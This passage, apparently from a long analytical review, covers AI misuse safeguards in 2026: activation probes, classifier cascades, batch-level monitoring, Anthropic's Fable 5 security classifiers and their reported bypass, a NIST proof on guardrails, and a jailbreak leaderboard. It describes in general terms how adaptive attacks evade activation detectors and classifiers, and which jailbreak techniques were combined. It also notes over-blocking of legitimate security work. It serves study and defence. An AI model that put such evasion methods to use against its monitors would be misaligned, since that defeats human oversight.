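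Google also uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with computer attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how ordinary probes failed on long prompts. They tested probes that read only the user's input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code.

The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. A harmful request of 200 tokens makes up about 0.02% of a million-token prompt, so it barely affects the average. Using the highest score instead avoids this but can cause false alarms, because a very long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high score. Google's probe scores windows of ten tokens, using learned weights for the tokens in each window, and takes the highest window score. The results below compare it with two simpler probes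 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as the classifier.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks disguised by an AI model, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Google's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
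| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Google's selected probe handled long inputs well but still missed two in five attacks that an AI model had disguised. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. When setting thresholds, they also weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so some misses reflect a choice to avoid disrupting programmers' legitimate work.

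The probe with the highest running average resembles Anthropic's, but Google's figures may not apply to Anthropic's probe because Anthropic trained it with a different loss and used every layer. The figures still suggest that Anthropic's test, which cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens, left out a difficult part of the problem.

Google also combined its probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is low, blocks it if the score is high, and sends it to the language model only if the score is in between. This cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty was large. OpenAI later adopted activation-based classifiers too. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it says it added them with GPT-5.6 to detect misuse for computer attacks.

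### Whether activations are harder to fool

Anthropic argues that a probe adds security because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal representations. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this directly. Their stored attacks came from people who were not trying to fool a probe, and the single discovery against the final system is too little evidence to settle the question.

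Academic researchers have tried this on small models, and most detectors did poorly. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (the study with the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting) tested four detectors that use activations or similar internal signals. One of them, HiddenDetect, checks whether activations in certain layers resemble those that precede a refusal. When the researchers adapted an automated attack to avoid this resemblance, HiddenDetect caught almost nothing. The attack both obtained harmful output and escaped detection 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% of the time on Vicuna, another open model from 2023. The researchers attribute this to the choice of layers, since an attacker can keep the monitored layers looking normal while the harmful processing shows up in others. Anthropic's probe reads every layer, so it doesn't have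 that particular weakness.

The study's own detector checks, at every layer, which prompts from a stored set of harmless ones have activations most similar to those of the incoming prompt. Harmless prompts stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, whereas jailbreaks tend to start near openly malicious prompts and move towards harmless ones. On Llama 2, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna, it still caught 85% when the attack was adapted to the detector.

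The attackers in these tests knew the model's weights and every detail of the detector. Someone using Claude or Gemini through a website doesn't have that information, and someone who has downloaded a model can run it without a detector. The tests show that activations can be manipulated, but this is probably harder for an ordinary user than the results suggest. On the other hand, a false positive rate of 5% on harmless prompts is a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system refuses.

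Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, used a model's activations to interrupt jailbreaks as well as detect them. They trained a separate classifier for each layer, then had the model skip the layers where a prompt looked most like a jailbreak. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. A 6% failure rate on harmless prompts would be far too high for a public service. They tested the defence only on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whose safety training had been removed, so that any protection had to come from the new method.

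They found similar differences between jailbreaks and harmless prompts in several other models, including GPT-J from 2021, but none had more than about 8 billion parameters. Both studies therefore used models that are small and old by the standards of 2026. Larger models may represent harmful requests more clearly, which would help a probe, or may understand disguises that these models could not follow. The tests on Claude and Gemini are better evidence about commercial systems, though they come from the companies that built those systems.

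### Looking for patterns across requests

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The paper reports an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for classifiers Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone will solve the problem and recommends that developers also monitor patterns across many requests, which it calls batch-level monitoring.

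An attacker learns whether each attempt was blocked and can use this to choose the next one, while a classifier that judges one exchange at a time doesn't consider earlier attempts. But automated attacks need a great many attempts, and a long run of blocked requests is suspicious even if no single request is worth investigating. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of prompts the system has already refused, because many of them together strongly suggest that someone is refining a jailbreak.

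Counting each account's flags can do much to separate attackers from harmless users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges at random, a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests has about a 1.4% chance of getting three or more flags, and practically no chance of getting ten. An automated attack would quickly get more than ten. But real false positives aren't random. A chemist may trigger the classifier every day, so a developer should look at what the flagged requests have in common before closing an account.

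UK AISI ran its attack on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans, and says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. It also spent months developing the method, whereas Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people. The result shows that an automated attack can break the classifiers, but not that an ordinary customer could have finished the attack unnoticed.

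Attackers can respond by spreading their attempts over many accounts. OpenAI says it acts against banned users who return under other accounts. It also lets companies that build products on its models label each of their users, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole company. OpenAI has agreed not to keep the models' answers for some business customers. It still screens those answers as they appear, but comparing them with later ones is much harder because it doesn't store them.

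*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a monitor that groups similar conversations and doesn't require information about which accounts belong together. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then compares the request with the centres of existing groups, which takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. The system keeps a list of each group's most suspicious members. If the new request scores high, or if the highest scores in its group add up to more than a threshold, a language model judges the group.

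In tests, the system added almost no delay to about 99% of requests, because the language model was rarely needed. It caught attacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor did. It also caught standard jailbreaks during two months of red teaming, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. They used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a commercial service would have far more.

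Tracking a series of requests can also make a monitor worse at other tasks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared monitors built on six open models. On harmful tasks split into smaller requests, ordinary monitors caught 69% to 84%, and sequential monitors caught 88% to 98%. But on injection attacks, the sequential monitors had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.71 (0.5 is no better than guessing), compared with 0.85 to 0.92 for the ordinary monitors. Another sequential design did well on both tests with the larger models, but with the smallest, which has 2 billion parameters, it caught only 46% of the injection attacks, fewer than the ordinary monitor.

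## June and July 2026: limits on attack code in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic applied its newest classifiers to computer security, which is much harder to restrict than chemical weapons. Its model Claude Fable 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any model the company had previously offered the public. Anthropic wanted to sell the model's other abilities while withholding this one. The trade publication SC Media reports that the safeguards combine a probe with a classifier. This design closely resembles the system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January.

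Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later version, Fable 5.1, explains how the company trained the classifier. Anthropic started with a collection of harmful security exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and kept adding attacks that automated red teamers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because these could allow large-scale misuse.

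### Why code is harder to restrict than weapons knowledge

Few people have an honest reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, but almost every programmer looks for flaws in code. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner does not want, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Defenders and attackers both have to find a vulnerability before they can repair or exploit it, so they may ask a model for the same help. The repair can also help an attacker, who may be able to work out from it what was wrong.

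Exploits also have defensive uses. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare tried an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on its own live code. The model combined several less serious flaws and wrote code to test whether anyone could exploit them. Mozilla used the same model to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in one version of its Firefox browser.

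Anthropic therefore does not try to block all vulnerability finding. It cites a long-standing view among security specialists, which the US government shares, that responsible disclosure of a flaw helps defenders more than attackers. That depends on defenders fixing flaws reasonably fast. A model that finds hundreds of flaws may give some organisations more than they can fix, which could shift the advantage to attackers.

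### Four categories of request

After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers are supposed to tell apart.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, an attempt to break into a client's network to find its weaknesses | Block for now |
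| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging a program | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits the first group because it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. The company admits that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as ways of avoiding detection, but thinks they could do too much harm.

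Penetration testing is legal only with the client's permission, so Anthropic expects to block it in Fable 5 until the company has better ways to limit it to people known to be legitimate.

Vulnerability finding can fall into either of the two dual-use categories. Anthropic counts it as low-risk if other widely available models can find the same flaw and as high-risk if they can't. The policy is sensible, since withholding help that people can easily get elsewhere protects hardly anyone. But it is an awkward rule for a classifier to learn, because the classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, often before the model has found it, and the right answer can change when a competitor releases a better model.

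The security classifiers do not cover some related subjects, such as cheating in games and scams that involve no malware. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and does not consider others harmful.

### The safety margin and the weaker model

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

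A simple calculation shows why a developer might do this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, a the cost of blocking a harmless request, and b the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking costs (1 − p) · a on average and answering costs p · b, so blocking is the cheaper choice when

p > a / (a + b).

Suppose answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The developer should then block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all requests just above that threshold are harmless. (The numbers are invented, and nobody can accurately measure the harm from answering a harmful request.) If a model is better at attacks, answering a harmful request does more harm, so the threshold falls and more harmless requests are blocked.

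Anthropic also found a way to reduce *a*. When its classifiers flag a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, instead of refusing, and the user sees a notice (The Hacker News, 2026). If this is a quarter as bad for the user as a refusal, the line in the example falls from 1% to about 0.25%. Transferring requests to a weaker model therefore makes a very wide margin easier to justify.

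Anthropic applied the same transfer to most questions about biology and chemistry, and to suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model.

Transferring a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 withholds only the help that Fable 5 could give and Opus 4.8 could not. According to Anthropic's original system card, Fable 5 with its classifiers performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tasks. If Opus 4.8 can help with an attack, the transfer does not prevent that help, so Opus 4.8 needs adequate safeguards of its own.

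### The same model for vetted organisations

On the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations the same model without the security safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. These organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic had started in April for people who defend important software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the programme has roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries.

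In the formula above, vetting changes p. The same request to test a network's defences might have a 2% chance of being harmful if it comes from an unknown user, and a 0.01% chance if it comes from a security firm that the developer has checked. With a threshold of 1%, the developer would block the unknown user's request and answer the firm's.

The model is poorly placed to do this check itself. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the September version, was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify.

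Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. Anthropic says it needs the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find false positives. It promised not to train models on the data and to delete nearly all of it after the 30 days. The retention may still be a serious objection to using the model for a company that handles confidential documents.

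Restricting Mythos 5 to so few organisations disadvantaged everyone else. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations hardly helps the industry. He thought defenders would benefit much more if everyone could use such a model on their own code. Fable 5's classifiers were partly meant to prevent that use.

### Tests before the release

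Before the launch, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty that found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. That was a fairly short test compared with the 3,700 hours of the February 2025 public demonstration, which did produce one. UK AISI had only a brief period with Fable 5 but made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

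Other, easier tests gave good results. When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's security evaluations. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, such as requests for help planning an attack, both plainly and with 30 published jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them, but the partner used existing attacks and did not adapt them to Fable 5.

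In a harder internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short task and could go back and try again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Anthropic claimed that no attacks succeeded on more complex and realistic tasks, but it did not claim this for the simple ones, which suggests that some attacks succeeded there.

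In early data, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's January system flagged, because a session can contain many exchanges and the 5% covers biology, chemistry and distillation as well as security.

### Three days online, then a suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past its safeguards. They had used the model to find several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

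The US government learned of the report, and on Friday 12 June it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether inside or outside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

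Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, and trained an improved classifier to block the bypass. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

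### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic calls the bypass minor, mainly because weaker models could do the same things. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones also found them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

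This is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because a flaw that every model can exploit is too easy to show what Fable 5 might have done with a difficult one. Finding out would require trying the technique on vulnerabilities that only the strongest models can find, and Anthropic does not report such a test.

The exploit also weakens the description of the bypass as minor. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, and its account of 30 June added the exploit. The categories it published in July class exploit development as high-risk dual use, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The classifiers therefore let through something that resembles what they were meant to stop, although Anthropic can fairly reply that an exploit Haiku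 4.5 can write adds very little danger.

The government's reasons are harder to establish, because most of what is public about them comes from Anthropic. The company says the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials described the bypass to it only verbally. According to Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed the directive but not the technical case for it. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He did not say there what the security concern had been.

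Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the order's aim was broader than its wording. He told Stokel-Walker that the administration had used export controls as a legal tool but really wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. If he is right, the bypass may have prompted the order without being the only reason for it. The technology site Techzine mentions a claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems for the National Security Agency within hours, which would explain some alarm about the underlying model regardless of what Amazon had found.

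Roughly 100 security specialists opposed the order in an open letter, as reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). They included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. They wrote that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Several signatories work for security companies and so have a commercial interest in good tools, but they are also best placed to judge how useful a few known vulnerabilities are to an attacker.

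Techzine agreed that the bypass was minor at most, though it admitted that it knew little about the details. It also suggested that Anthropic had helped to create the alarm with its own warnings about Mythos, and now wanted to write rules for the whole industry that would suit its own business.

Anthropic also objected more broadly that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over each one would stop nearly all new releases. The record of earlier classifiers supports the claim about jailbreaks. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. On the public evidence, what Amazon's researchers obtained did not justify withdrawing the model from everyone. The government may have had other evidence, but it would need to publish some of it to make a convincing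 case.

### The retrained classifier

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure alone would be less reassuring, because an attacker can try again after being blocked.

The figure also applies to only one technique. Experiments by Peng and colleagues showed that a classifier retrained on an attack usually does worse against altered versions of it. Anthropic reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats this judgment, relying on Anthropic's account. If that account is accurate, the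 original order is harder to explain, because the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got past.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so these flags were errors by its own rules, and they affected many programmers who had no interest in security. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that the return left open what would happen after the next jailbreak. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It also opened a programme on HackerOne for reports about Fable 5 and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

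### Defenders who got the weaker model

Security professionals had complained about false positives even before the suspension. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, who found that the safeguards reacted to anything loosely connected with security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, thought the safeguards were responding to keywords. If so, they had the same fault as earlier classifiers that flagged harmless sentences containing the word "ignore".

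Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. A few weeks later, Anthropic published a list of benign uses that included incident response and log analysis, so at least some of these transfers were probably mistakes rather than intended policy.

These are the first impressions of a few people, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They are compatible with Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions, because that figure is an average over all users and a poor guide to how the safeguards treat people whose legitimate work most resembles an attack. If security work made up 3% of all sessions, for example, the classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and the total could still be below 5%.

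Anthropic did not really dispute the complaints. It had said at launch that the safeguards were stricter than it would like, and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, conceded that they triggered a little too easily.

The blogger thezvi defends the choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos, so users would realistically have had Opus 4.8 in all of their sessions instead of 5% of them. This argument is strong for most users but weaker for a security analyst whom the classifiers send to Opus 4.8 nearly every time. That analyst gets almost nothing new from Fable 5, along with a higher price and 30 days of data retention. False positives can also drive away a developer's customers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases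 new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

### Looser limits from August to November

Anthropic reduced the number of interventions in several steps.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Update to Fable 5's biology safeguards | About 85% fewer biology transfers |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session for some users |
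| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer security blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The August figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and the September one from Axios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the November figures, which Anthropic measured in early testing. If the two reductions in security interventions applied to the same users, about 16% of the original number would remain (0.4 × 0.4). This estimate is rough, because the September figure covers only some users and Anthropic may have counted differently each time.

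In September, Anthropic improved the classifier to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also changed its policy to let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which people write programs. Fable 5.1 still blocks the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic says attackers do this more often than defenders, although some people have harmless reasons for it. The company kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was better at attacks.

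Its own tests give some support to treating finding flaws separately from exploiting them. In one, each of three models looked for a flaw in open-source programs and tried to turn it into an attack. In the other, each tried to write working exploits for known flaws in Firefox. All three ran without safeguards.

| Model | Trials in which it found a flaw | Flaws it turned into full control of a program | Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts |
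|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 |

The models were about equally good at finding flaws but differed greatly in how well they exploited them. Blocking exploits therefore withholds much more of the strongest model's advantage than blocking vulnerability searches would. However, the first test counted any flaw that crashed a program, and every program in it was known to have one, so it can't show which model finds the subtlest flaws.

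According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Anthropic also says an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. In July, Anthropic had classed such finds as high-risk dual use. If Fable 5.2 follows the September rule on source code, Anthropic now permits some of the help it first meant to withhold. The company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but outsiders would need to test this with new attacks.

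Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. For people who need such help, Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5, its less restricted model. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. Customers benefit from the model's ability to find flaws but don't get direct access to it, so Anthropic can offer the product to many more organisations than it could vet for Mythos itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

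On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for models with less blocking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three levels of access for different kinds of work, with the original Glasswing partners moving to the one called Specialized Access. Anthropic had said it needed better controls before it could allow high-risk dual-use work, and the program puts these in place for applicants who qualify.

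### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced security requests. An Axios report, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

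Both companies thus use identity to decide who gets the strongest security abilities, but when a public user's request is blocked, Fable 5 passes it to an older model, whereas Astra refuses it. A refusal is worse for a legitimate user, so by the calculation above OpenAI has a stronger reason to keep its safety margin narrow, unless it expects a missed attack with Astra to do correspondingly more damage.

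## June to December 2026: what a jailbreak costs and how much harm it allows

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every jailbreak. Guardrails are rules or filters that restrict an AI system, including classifiers and refusals. If every safeguard can be jailbroken, it matters how much effort finding a jailbreak takes and how much harm it allows. Over the following months, FAR.AI estimated the effort in dollars, and Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum each drafted a scale for rating the harm.

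### What the proof establishes

The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

Vassilev first assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. A policy forbids some prompts. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence. A checker C receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and C(T, p) = 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The theorem says that for every checker there is a true statement T about a forbidden prompt such that

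C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

Vassilev uses the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose the checker could verify, for some forbidden prompt x, that printing x takes a program longer than n bits. Someone could then write a program that tries all the forbidden prompts and possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof, and then prints the prompt x. If n is a million, writing n into the program takes about 20 bits. If the rest of the code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits, yet it prints a prompt that supposedly needs a program longer than that. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof,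 even though infinitely many of these statements are true.

The difficulty is in Vassilev's next step, a single sentence concluding that some prompts will therefore evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't verify is about how short a program could produce the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. Vassilev also defines the prompts in the theorem as ones that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks. As written, the search program also has to pick out the forbidden prompts, so the argument assumes a program that can recognise all of them, which is most of what a perfect filter would need.

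A filter that refuses everything is also a counterexample to the conclusion as literally stated, because it has no jailbreaks. A correct version of the claim therefore has to require the filter to let harmless prompts through.

A second theorem covers real models, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter, though it would be far too long to compile. In one of the two cases in Vassilev's proof, the statement about x is false. He counts the checker's failure to verify it as confirming the theorem, but a checker should reject a false statement.

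His practical advice doesn't depend on any of this. He recommends constant red teaming, updates after each discovery, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He told NIST the aim is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". The adaptive attacks that broke most of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* support this advice better than the proof does.

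### Proofs with the missing condition

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes the condition that Vassilev's conclusion lacks. It considers a guardrail that decides whether a computer may run a program chosen by an AI agent. The guardrail is "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks only dangerous ones. No guardrail can be both, because it would have to correctly decide whether each possible program is dangerous, and no algorithm can do that. A finite blacklist can't even be sound, since there are infinitely many dangerous programs. Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that filters on a model's answers face a similar problem.

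The result still allows a sound guardrail that also blocks some harmless programs. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 is a step towards such a guardrail, although nobody has proved that it is sound.

Ball and colleagues (2025) used cryptography for a different kind of proof, about filters that have much less computing power than the model they protect. If a prompt hides its request inside a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, the model may be able to solve it when the filter can't. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) describes this as an existence proof, because it relies on a model specially constructed to solve the puzzle and carry out the hidden request. The proof is therefore weak evidence about any particular commercial model, but it gives a formal version of the rule that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects.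 Small filters that screen all traffic are the most exposed to this kind of attack.

Limiting the length of prompts makes the problem finite but doesn't make it easy. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) asks whether there is a defence d, no longer than β, that works against every prompt p no longer than L:

∃d (|d| ≤ β) ∀p (|p| ≤ L) ψ(d, p).

ψ(d, p) means that defence d leaks nothing on prompt p and still gives the required answers to a fixed list of harmless prompts. In the worst case, finding a defence that satisfies this for every prompt belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists think is even harder than those whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Even checking a proposed defence is hard, because that means ruling out a leak for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of exactly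 100 tokens.

Some real systems may be easier to defend than a worst-case result suggests. A prompt that defeats a filter may exist but take too long to find to be practical, or it may work only once and produce something the attacker could have found in a library. Finding out whether either is true of a particular system requires testing it.

### Sixty-seven techniques in combination

One way to measure how hard a model is to jailbreak is to time an expert doing it. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that UK AISI had broken every system it tested, but that for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting harmful biology content took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance.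 This suggests that resistance comes mostly from deliberate work on safeguards.

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak depends heavily on the expert, so FAR.AI automated the search. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collects 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some embed the harmful request in other text, such as a story or a document to complete. Others add a persona or a false claim of authority, change the form of the text, or ask a fixed follow-up question. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random from over 100 million valid ones, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500 by hand.

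The researchers tested these on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, using 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the goals were technical requests whose content is dangerous even without any stated intention, and the other half were simpler but plainly malicious.

Running every combination on every goal would have been very expensive, so the test had three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight goals in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. Combinations that passed both stages were tested on all 72 goals. Timm and colleagues counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72.

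| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the red teamer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Each jailbreak in the table is universal in at least one domain. More than three quarters of the red teamer's combinations met this standard against Grok 4.5, although the red teamer hadn't adapted them to any particular model. Claude Opus 4.8, which receives flagged requests from Fable 5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test.

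The zeros apply only to fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from the target's responses, such as the one UK AISI published in February, because these cost too much to run on so many goals. According to an August article in AI Frontiers, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, somebody had already found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

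### Missed successes and the 75% bar

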